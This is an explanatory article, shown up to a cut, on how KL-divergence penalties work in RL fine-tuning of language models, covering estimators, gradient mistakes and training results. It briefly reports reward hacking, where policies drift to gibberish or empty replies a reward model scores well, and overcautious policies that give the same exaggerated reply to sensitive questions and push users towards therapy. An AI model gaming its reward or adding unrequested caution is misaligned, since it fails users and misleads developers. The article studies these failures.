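# KL divergence between language model policies: what it measures and whether it keeps outputs natural

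## The KL penalty and what its number means

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, introduced by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler in 1951, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. When developers train a language model further, they use it to measure how far the model has moved from an earlier version, and they often penalise that movement. Many of them expect the penalty to keep the model's text natural. Whether they are right depends partly on what the number means, which is easy to misread.

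A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of all the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so a language model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this a policy, and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) sets out the correspondence.

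In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, some procedure scores each response, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. For a maths problem, the procedure can check the answer. For open-ended writing, developers mostly rely on a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score responses. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores highly and people would reject. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives gibberish as an example.

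The common precaution is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward by β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most systems that train on human preferences still used the penalty in 2026. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* reports that many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents leave it out.

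### One token

Suppose that at some point in a response only three tokens can come next. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For each token, take the log-ratio: the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. Then average the log-ratios, weighting each by how often the policy picks that token:

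KL(policy || reference) = Σ policy(y) × log( policy(y) / reference(y) )

| Token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3365 | 0.2355 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4055 | −0.0811 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6931 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.0851 |

The KL divergence at this token is 0.085 nats. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A log-ratio of one nat means the policy makes a text e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as the reference model does, and a log-ratio of 10 nats means 22,026 times.

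Two of the three log-ratios in the table are negative because the policy has become less likely than the reference model to write B or C. The weighted average is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines the KL divergence for whole responses by the same formula, summed over every possible string. That sum has infinitely many terms, so engineers estimate it from sampled responses.

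*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) offers in passing a helpful way to read the number, in terms of a reader who knows both models and has to work out which of them wrote a text. If the policy wrote it, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence the text gives for the right answer. One token at 0.085 nats gives almost no evidence. A response at 10 nats typically shifts the odds by a factor of about 22,000, which is enough to identify the policy as the writer.

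Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result. If the reference model's probabilities are the weights and the ratio is inverted, the same three tokens give 0.092 nats instead of 0.085. The gap is small here because the two distributions are close, but it grows when one model does something the other almost never does. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the reference model gives one of them a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, KL(policy || reference) is 2.76 nats. If the reference model gives the token 0.5 and the policy cuts it to 0.001, the divergence is only 0.69 nats. KL(policy || reference) is therefore more sensitive to the policy adopting a rare behavior than to it dropping a common one. In the limit, the divergence is infinite if the policy writes something to which the reference model gives zero probability, but only log 2, or 0.69 nats,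 if the policy completely abandons half of what the reference model would write.

The KL penalty uses KL(policy || reference), which is weighted by the policy's own samples. Lambert, like most of the field, calls this the reverse KL. Ordinary supervised training on example texts minimises KL in the other direction, from the data to the model, which penalises the model for missing things that the data contain. Below, KL divergence means KL(policy || reference) unless stated otherwise.

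Engineers often call KL divergence "KL distance", but reasoning with it as a distance can mislead because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. With a true distance, if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be very far from C. With KL divergence, a policy can stay close to a model that imitates people well and still be far from people. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose a human writer never does some particular thing, the reference model gives it a probability of 0.5% because its training data did not quite rule it out, and the policy copies the reference model perfectly. The KL divergence from human to reference is then 0.005 nats and the divergence from policy to reference is zero, but the divergence from policy to human is infinite.

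### A whole response

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. So the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

log( policy(response) / reference(response) ) = Σ log( policy(token | text so far) / reference(token | text so far) )

This is the chain rule, which *Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2019) states both for single samples, as here, and for averages. Averaging both sides over responses sampled from the policy gives the version that matters for training, in which the KL divergence of a whole response equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at its tokens (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025). The sum includes the token that ends the response, so changes in response length count too. The "text so far" is always the policy's,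 so at every position the formula compares what the two models would write next after that text, even if the reference model would rarely have produced it.

Small per-token divergences add up over a long response. A policy that averages 0.02 nats per token looks almost identical to its reference model, since a typical token is only about 2% more probable under the policy. Over 500 tokens, though, the divergence totals 10 nats, which makes a typical response about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference.

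Some papers report the total KL for a response and others report the average per token, so a figure is close to useless unless the paper says which it is. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 50-token reply, but 400 nats over a 20,000-token chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before its answer). The choice also changes what the penalty rewards. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on training a model to stay near a teacher model, shows that with a fixed β, a penalty on the total acts on a response with strength β times its length, so it can favour short responses just because they are short. Dividing by the length removes that effect. Because training recipes differ in this choice, β = 0.05 may restrain the model much more in one recipe than in another.

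Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to consider the total KL divergence over a response rather than the average per token. That seems right for judging what a policy can do, because one large departure from the reference model is enough to produce a strange response, and averaging dilutes that departure across the ordinary tokens around it. A total of 10 nats over 500 tokens could come from 0.02 nats at every token, or from 10 nats at one token and zero at the other 499.

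Real fine-tuned models look more like the second case than one might guess. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions solved problems from a mathematics competition, and the team compared the next-token distributions before and after training at every position of the solutions. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change in one version, which was trained without a KL penalty, and more than 98% showed almost no change in the other. Averaged over many responses, the change was greatest near the beginning and rose modestly again towards the end, but within individual responses large changes occurred sporadically throughout. The team measured these changes with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric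 relative of KL divergence that can't exceed log 2, so the percentages don't convert into nats. They still show that a per-token average can be a poor description of nearly all the tokens it covers.

The KL divergence in the penalised objective is also averaged over all the training prompts. Amini and colleagues note that researchers likewise report it as a mean over a collection of prompts. A mean of 0.1 nats could come from 0.1 nats on every prompt, or from 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the other ninety-nine.

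### What a KL budget permits

A KL budget is an upper limit on the total KL divergence of a response or of a longer episode, such as a conversation. A short derivation shows what a policy can do within a budget of, say, 10 nats, and nearly every later argument about the penalty relies on it.

Choose any property that a response either has or lacks: it contains a Chinese character, it is empty, it recommends a therapist. Probability theory calls this an event. Let q be the probability of the event under the reference model and p its probability under the policy. Now think of a response as arriving in two stages, first the answer to the yes-or-no question and then the rest of the text. The chain rule splits the KL divergence accordingly:

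KL(policy || reference) = [KL of the yes-or-no answer] + p × [KL among responses with the property] + (1 − p) × [KL among responses without it]

No KL divergence is negative, so dropping the last two terms can only make the right-hand side smaller. What remains is the KL divergence between two weighted coins:

KL(policy || reference) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that throwing away detail never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses it in this form and also derives a cruder version that is easy to calculate mentally. If K is the KL divergence, then p is at most (K + log 2) / log(1/q).

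A policy can meet this limit exactly by changing only how often the event happens, while keeping the reference model's relative probabilities among responses with the property and among those without it. If such a policy always produces the event, its KL divergence is log(1/q), an identity that *Lower tails via relative entropy* (2021) states for conditioning on any event. One could build this policy without any training by sampling repeatedly from the reference model and outputting the first response that has the property.

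Since log(22,026) is 10, a budget of 10 nats is enough to turn an event that the reference model produces once in 22,026 responses into one that the policy produces every time. A one-in-a-billion event would need 20.7 nats to become certain. With 10 nats it can still reach about 52%. Solving the inequality for a few other cases gives the highest probability that each budget allows:

| Probability under the reference | At 1 nat | At 10 nats | At 20 nats |
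|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | certain | certain |
| 1 in 22,026 | 14% | certain | certain |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 76% | certain |
| 1 in a billion | 6% | 52% | 97% |

The column for 1 nat is the surprising one, I'd expect, for most readers of training logs.

With a KL divergence of 1 nat, a policy can produce an event in about 6% of responses even if its probability under the reference model is one in a billion. At 0.01 nats, the event can still occur in roughly one response out of 1,250. Such large increases are possible because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making an event a thousand times rarer under the reference model adds only 6.9 nats to the KL divergence required to make it certain.

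Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the inequality still holds when p, q and the KL divergence are all averaged over many pairs of distributions, such as one pair per prompt. So a mean KL divergence of 1 nat limits how often an event happens across all prompts taken together, but it doesn't guarantee the same limit for any single prompt or small group of prompts.

A fixed per-token KL also becomes a looser limit as responses get longer. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 50-token reply has a total of 1 nat, and the probability of the one-in-22,026 event can reach 14%. A 500-token reply has a total of 10 nats, and the event can become certain.

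Cohen and colleagues ran their experiments with KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats per 256-token episode, which they regard as fairly tight. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant, reports KL divergences that were typically below 100 nats. Since e^100 is about 2.7 × 10^43, a total near 100 nats would permit practically any event with nonzero probability under the reference model. The penalty coefficient was 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats reduced the reward by only 0.1 points. On that reward model's scale, a 0.1-point lead corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

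These figures are upper bounds on what a policy could do within a given KL budget, and most policies will not come close to them. Training moves probability towards outputs that the reward favours and the algorithm happens to find, so if strange text earns no extra reward, training will probably not make it much more common. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. A small one gives a guarantee only against events that are rare enough under the reference model for the size of the budget.

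### Kinds of unnatural output

Papers differ on what the penalty is meant to prevent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) mentions "low-quality or unnatural language", and *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) mentions incoherent outputs. Amini and colleagues write that the constraint keeps a model fluent. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the penalty as a way to preserve a language model's distributional properties, which is a much broader aim because a model can lose its variety and remain fluent. Below, "unnatural" means text that a competent writer would not produce in the given setting, and it covers several defects that have little in common.

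The most obvious of them is gibberish, which includes strings that form no words, sentences that do not parse, and runs of special characters. Gibberish tends to add many nats to the KL divergence because the reference model gives each new token a low probability. If the reference model gives each token of a nonsense string a probability of one in a thousand and the policy writes the string with certainty, each token adds 6.9 nats, and a 20-token string adds 138.

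Loops are different because each sentence is still good on its own, even when the model writes it forty times. The first repetition may be improbable under the reference model, but later ones follow a pattern already in the text, and a model trained to continue text tends to continue patterns. Most of the KL penalty may therefore come from the start of the loop.

An answer can also mix languages, for example by switching from English to Chinese halfway through and perhaps back again. Each stretch can be correct in its own language, so that only the few tokens at the switch are odd. Lambert lists language switching as a sign that optimisation has gone wrong, along with repeated text and excessive special characters.

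His list also includes mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that reaches an extremely wrong answer. This is an example of fluent text with strange content, where the grammar and vocabulary are fine but what the text says is odd, or it is odd that anyone would write it there. An empty reply can count too. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, a model in the role of a teacher learned to answer its student with empty messages, which contain no spelling mistakes but which few teachers would send repeatedly.

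The last kind shows up only in the distribution of responses, because each response can be plausible on its own. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, at an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy and professional help to users who had expressed any displeasure. Someone who read one of these replies might find it a little cautious, but after a hundred they would see that no person talks like this.

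Although KL divergence compares whole distributions, the direction of the penalty makes it less sensitive to a loss of variety. A policy that always gives one reply, which the reference model would give once in a hundred times, has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, however long the reply is and however many alternatives have disappeared. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) limits the loss of variety using the average similarity between two responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average can differ between policy and reference by at most the square root of the KL divergence of the whole response. Once that divergence reaches one nat, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. At a fixed average divergence per token, the limit also loosens with the square root of the response's length.

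The event bound implies that whether a low KL divergence excludes any one of these defects depends on how probable the defect is under the reference model and how large the total KL divergence becomes in an actual training run.

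## Estimating KL divergence from sampled responses

Engineers estimate the KL divergence from samples because the exact sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 strings of exactly 20 tokens. Amini and colleagues point out that efficient algorithms for computing the exact sum exist for some very simple language models, but nobody should expect one for neural networks.

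Estimating KL divergence from sampled responses takes little computation. Generating a response already produces the policy's probability for each token, and one pass of the reference model over the finished text gives the reference probabilities of the same tokens. The response's log-ratio, calculated from these probabilities, is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, meaning that it is right on average, although the estimate from a single response can be far off.

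### Three estimators

John Schulman collected three formulas in a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), and most training code uses one of them. All three depend only on r, the reference model's probability of the sampled text divided by the policy's:

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

Here they are for the three-token example, in which the policy's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reference model's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The averages weight each token by its probability under the policy.

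| Token | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.714 | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| C | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average | 1 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation | 0.455 | 0.391 | 0.054 | 0.076 |

k1 is just the log-ratio. Its average is the true KL divergence, 0.085 nats, but its standard deviation is more than four times that. Shrinking the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 2,100 sampled tokens with k1 and about 80 with k3.

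A KL divergence is never negative, but k1 is negative for B and C, and it can be negative for whole responses too. For responses of ten tokens, each drawn from these distributions, the KL divergence would be 0.85 nats, yet about 23% of sampled responses would have a negative log-ratio. At 100 tokens, about 2% would. The average over a small batch can also be negative, which Amini and colleagues warn can cause problems in training methods that rely on a non-negative KL.

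Very negative log-ratios are rare, though. Over samples from the policy, r averages exactly 1, because Σ policy × (reference / policy) = Σ reference = 1. Since r is never negative, it can exceed 22,026 in at most 1 in 22,026 samples on average, so a log-ratio below −10 nats is at least that rare. No similar bound applies to large positive log-ratios.

k3 relies on the same fact. Since r − 1 averages zero, adding it to k1 doesn't change the average. It is positive exactly when k1 is negative, so it cancels much of the noise. Statisticians call a term like this a control variate. One could add any multiple of r − 1 and stay unbiased, but the best multiple is hard to calculate, so Schulman settled on 1, which also guarantees that k3 is never negative (log r is never greater than r − 1).

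k2 is never negative either, but it is biased. In the table it averages 0.080 instead of 0.085. It works as an approximation because it agrees with the KL divergence to second order when the two distributions are close, and it gets worse as they separate. Schulman compared all three estimators on pairs of bell curves. At a true KL divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2 was off by only 0.2%. At 0.5 nats k2 was off by 25%. The standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, so by half a nat most of k3's advantage had already gone.

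k3 can also vary more than k1. Take the earlier case of two possible tokens, where the policy cuts the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.001 and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats. For that token, r is 500 and k3 is 493, while for the other token k3 is only 0.19. The average of k3 is still right, but more than two-thirds of it comes from a token that the policy draws once in a thousand times. In a batch of 100 tokens, there is a 90% chance that this token never appears, and the k3 estimate is then 0.19 instead of 0.69. The standard deviation per token is 15.6 for k3 and 0.22 for k1.

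Amini and colleagues calculate the covariance of k1 and r − 1. Their result implies that k3 is less noisy than k1 exactly when the variance of r is below twice the sum of the two KL divergences, KL(policy || reference) and KL(reference || policy). The variance of r is 0.21 in the three-token example, where the limit is 0.35, and 249 in the two-token example, where the limit is 6.9. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, add that the variance of k3 can be infinite, and they reject Schulman's description of k3 as strictly better. The variance of k3 becomes a problem whenever training suppresses a behavior that the reference model still has, which is often the purpose of the training.

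### Using the whole next-token distribution

k1, k2 and k3 use only the token that the policy happened to draw, although both networks have computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use all of those probabilities. At each position of a sampled response, they calculate the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, just as in the three-token example, and they add up the results over the response. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random quantity by its average given something already known (in this case, the text so far). Amini and colleagues prove that the estimate remains unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of k1.

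In the 100-token version of the example, every position has the same pair of distributions, so the Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 8.5 nats for every response and has no variance. Summing k1 over the tokens gives a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, and summing k3 gives 0.76 nats. In real text, the distributions at each position depend on the preceding tokens, so the Rao-Blackwellised estimate still varies with the text the policy samples and the length of the response.

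Amini and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. Their estimator had substantially lower variance than k1 and gave the most stable estimates of any method in the study. The existing alternatives to k1 did not meaningfully reduce the variance, and the variance of k3 could grow without bound. They also derived a version for the gradient, which made training runs differ less from one another. Models trained with it were more often on the frontier between reward and KL divergence, meaning that no other model in the comparison had both a higher reward and a lower KL.

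The method needs no extra passes through either network, but it has to store the full distributions. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, storing one distribution at every position of a 20,000-token chain of thought takes about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares ways to use less memory, such as keeping only the K most likely tokens at each position or drawing a few extra tokens. The extra draws take little compute because they are single tokens that need no continuation or reward. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, calculate the exact sum over the most likely tokens and add one random draw to represent all the others, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In a synthetic test, ignoring the other tokens gave a smaller error than including the random draw when there were few samples, but a larger error with enough samples.

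### The gradient is a separate problem

An estimator can give excellent estimates of the KL divergence for someone reading a training log and still be useless for estimating its gradient, which the training algorithm uses. The gradient describes how the KL divergence would change if each weight in the network changed slightly.

Write S(y) for the gradient of log policy(y), the change in the weights that makes response y more probable. For any estimator k, the product rule of calculus gives

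gradient of Σ policy(y) × k(y) = average of [k(y) × S(y)] + average of [gradient of k(y)]

where both averages are over responses sampled from the policy. The first term exists because a change in the weights changes which responses the policy writes. The second exists because the same change alters the value of k for any given response.

Training code usually includes only one of the two terms. If the estimator is part of the reward, the code treats k as a fixed number and subtracts β × k from the response's score, which produces the first term. If the estimator is used as a loss, the code differentiates k, which produces the second.

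S averages to zero because Σ policy(y) × S(y) is the gradient of Σ policy(y), which always equals 1.

The gradient of k1 is S, which doesn't involve the reference model because that model's probabilities don't depend on the policy's weights. Since S averages to zero, using k1 as a loss only adds noise and doesn't move the policy towards the reference model on average. The second term therefore vanishes and the first is the whole gradient, so using k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average.

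The gradient of k2 is the log-ratio times S, or k1 × S. So using k2 as a loss also gives the correct gradient, as long as the responses come from the current policy, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − r) × S. The S term averages to zero over the policy's responses, and multiplying by r turns an average over those responses into one over the reference model's. The average gradient is therefore −Σ reference(y) × S(y), which is the gradient of KL(reference || policy). Code that uses k3 as a loss minimises this divergence instead of KL(policy || reference), which is usually the intended one. Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

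If k3 goes in the reward, the resulting gradient is the correct gradient minus the gradient of KL(reference || policy). Near the reference model these two gradients nearly cancel, and further away the penalty can push in the wrong direction. The table shows this for the three-token example. It gives the average push that each version of the penalty exerts on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The policy writes A more often than the reference model does, so a working penalty should lower A's logit and raise those of B and C.

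| Form of the penalty | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss (correct) | −0.176 | +0.098 | +0.078 |
| k3 as a loss | −0.200 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| k1 as a loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.022 |

Using k3 as a penalty in the reward moves the policy away from the reference model. The penalty is largest for C, a token the policy already writes too rarely, so training discourages the policy from writing it.

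k3 as a loss looks harmless here, but it has become the default in a lot of code. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, uses it. Liu and colleagues compare the factors that multiply S. If the policy likes a text far more than the reference model does, the correct factor is the log-ratio, which keeps growing, while the factor for k3 levels off at 1. At a log-ratio of 10 nats, k3 as a loss pulls back with a tenth of the correct force. In the other direction it overreacts. For the abandoned token with r = 500, the correct factor is −6.2 and k3 gives −499.

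KL(reference || policy) is the wrong direction for detecting unnatural output, because it barely increases when the policy starts producing text the reference model would almost never write. If the policy raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one half, KL(reference || policy) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(policy || reference) is 9.7. The event bound also holds only for KL(policy || reference).

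Tang and Munos note that the regularisation from k3 comes entirely from r − 1, the term Schulman added only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the average estimate unchanged but double the strength of the regularisation, and removing it would eliminate the regularisation.

Zhang and Ba fix k3 by multiplying it by the policy's probability of the token divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This quotient always equals 1, so the estimate doesn't change, but its gradient is S, which restores the missing first term. The total gradient becomes (k3 + 1 − r) × S, which equals k1 × S.

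### How an early token affects the rest

The derivation above treats a response as a single unit. GRPO code applies the penalty to each token separately, which loses part of the gradient even with a correct estimator. Suppose the policy writes a slightly unusual token that leads it into 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a log-ratio of 1 nat. In the gradient of the whole response's KL divergence, the unusual token's term is multiplied by the sum of its own log-ratio and all those that follow, which is above 20. With a per-token loss, it is multiplied only by the token's own small log-ratio. Training then does little to discourage the token that led to the gibberish, though it still discourages the gibberish once it has begun.

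Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, focus on this omission. They argue that putting the KL penalty in the reward, the obvious remedy, doesn't work in GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every response in a group is correct. The rewards are equal, so there is nothing to learn from the group. Adding a KL penalty makes the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation then scales these differences up to a standard deviation of 1, whatever the value of β. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed when they put the KL in the reward. Their method normalises the rewards first, then subtracts, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards.

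Zhang and Ba accept that including the later log-ratios gives the correct gradient for the stated objective. But they found that it didn't help when training on long chains of thought with reliable rewards, and they recommend a per-token loss there. Noise could explain this result. Over thousands of tokens, the sum of later log-ratios is a very noisy signal for one early token, and a correct gradient with enough noise can train a model worse than an incorrect gradient with little noise.

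### Training comparisons

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the options most directly, in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. They tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and as a loss, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The training algorithm compared each reward with the average of the others for the same prompt and did not divide by the standard deviation, so Yao and colleagues' objection to KL in the reward doesn't apply.

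With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β in both models. With k1 as a loss, training became unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at every value except 0.1 for Llama. In the stable runs, Qwen did about as well as with no penalty, as expected, since this loss's gradient averages zero. Training went smoothly with the other two options, k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss.

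Of those two, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6.21% higher in relative terms on mathematics problems and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). The correct gradient therefore helped on both kinds of task, but not consistently more on the unfamiliar ones. The comparison may partly reflect penalty strength, because the two penalties differ in strength at the same β and log-ratio, and performance fell as β rose in both set-ups.

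Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 mathematics prompts, with β = 0.5. When they used k1 as a loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty. With k2 or k3 as the loss, rewards were lower than without a penalty. The model trained with k2 stayed closer to the reference model than the one trained with k3, its rewards varied less, and its next-token distributions remained slightly more spread out.

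Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics. In their main large-model setting, adding the later log-ratios raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, and kept the policy closer to the reference model than the usual per-token losses did. Zhang and Ba report larger gains over GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model with access to a search engine rose from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. Because they also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy's own weights, we can't tell from these figures how much the better estimator contributed.

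*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, draws on this kind of evidence to recommend putting the KL penalty in the reward until training libraries adopt the corrected k3. This advice is sound for algorithms like the one Shah and colleagues used, but risky for GRPO with its usual normalisation. The guide also recommends that teams report which estimator they used and where they put it. Nominally identical recipes give different results in three common libraries, partly because the libraries average the loss over tokens differently.

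All of these experiments scored answers to questions that have a correct answer, and they measured accuracy and stability, not whether the text was natural. They show that "trained with a KL penalty" can describe a penalty that works as intended, one that acts in the opposite KL direction, one that does nothing on average, or one that wrecks the model. Any claim about whether the penalty kept a model's text natural depends on which of these the training code contained.

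### Stale samples

The derivations so far assume that the responses come from the current policy. In large training runs, they often come from a slightly older copy of the weights, because generating responses on one group of machines while another group updates the policy saves time. Averaging the log-ratio over the older copy's responses no longer gives the KL divergence of the current policy.

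The textbook correction, importance sampling, weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old copy. It works poorly for long texts because the ratio is a product over all the tokens. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable than the old copy did, the weight is about 21,000, and a few responses like that dominate the batch. According to Shah and colleagues, practitioners either weight each token separately or leave the correction out, and none of the four combinations of estimator and placement is unbiased in this setting. Liu and colleagues find that the correction is usually missing when the KL term is a loss. When the KL term is part of the reward, it receives the weighting that the algorithm already applies to rewards.

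A biased penalty can still be useful. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with increasing delays between generating responses and training on them. Training became unstable without a KL penalty, and also with k1 as a loss or k3 in the reward. It remained stable with k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, even with β as low as 0.005. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, where k1 in the reward again produced the better final model. Much of the benefit in these runs probably comes from limiting how far the policy moves from the version that generated its training data, rather than from keeping its text natural.

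### Rounding errors

When the policy and the reference model are nearly equal, as they are at the start of training, the log-ratio is a small difference between two log-probabilities of much larger magnitude, so rounding can distort it. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has gaps of 0.0625 between neighbouring numbers around 10. If the software stores log-probabilities near −10 in this format, it will record a difference of 0.02 nats as either zero or at least three times the true value.

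Amos (2026) catalogues errors of this kind in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* and finds them even in 32-bit arithmetic. k3 has another source of error because it subtracts log r from r − 1, and the two are almost equal when r is near 1. For a log-ratio of 0.0001, the true k3 is 0.000000005, but rounding r to 32 bits can introduce an error of 0.00000006, about twelve times as much. The computed k3 can then be negative, although the exact value never is. Amos gives rewritten formulas that avoid most of these errors.

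It is less clear whether this affects training. Amos tested only the arithmetic, and notes that in reinforcement learning the gradient from the reward may outweigh the errors. In 32-bit arithmetic the errors are tiny in absolute terms, but low precision makes small per-token KL values suspect. A consistent error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 20,000-token response.

### What a logged KL curve can hide

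Even with a correct estimator, fresh samples and precise arithmetic, a logged KL value includes only the responses in the batch. Suppose a policy writes a certain 20-token nonsense string once in 10,000 responses, and the reference model assigns each token a probability of 0.001. The log-ratio of that response is 129 nats, but because the response is so rare, it contributes only 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. With 256 responses per batch, about 2.5% of batches contain it, and in those the logged value jumps by about half a nat. Over 250 batches this would happen about six times, and most people would take the spikes for noise or smooth them away.

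The logged value can also be badly wrong. If the nonsense ran on for 2,000 tokens instead of 20, it would add 1.4 nats to the true KL divergence, but 97.5% of the logged points would still not include it. Those points would be too low. The estimates would remain unbiased because the rare batch containing the nonsense would raise the logged value by more than 50 nats, which offsets the shortfall in the other batches.

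A better estimator doesn't solve this. For such a response r is practically zero, so k3 is approximately k1 minus 1. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator includes every possible next token, but only after prefixes that the policy actually wrote. It would therefore include the first token of the nonsense string even in batches where the string never appeared. That token wouldn't reveal the problem, because the policy starts the string less often than the reference model would write the same token there. The large log-ratios come from later tokens, which the estimator misses because their prefixes aren't in the batch.

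Reading the samples has the same limit. If someone reads all 256 responses in a batch and finds nothing strange, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.2% of the policy's responses are strange.

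## The view that the penalty keeps outputs natural

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so text to which it assigns high probability should resemble human writing. A policy that stays close to that model should keep writing that way while the reward improves some particular quality. This is why many developers use the KL penalty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists the penalty's usual aims as stabilising results, preserving fluency and mitigating reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways the developers did not intend.

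### Melodies and molecules

The idea is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies were dull, and 63% of its notes belonged to a run that repeated one note too often. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key. The rules covered only a small part of what makes a melody pleasant, so the network had to keep what it had learned about the rest from real songs. To preserve this, they froze a copy of the original network as a reference model and penalised KL divergence from it.

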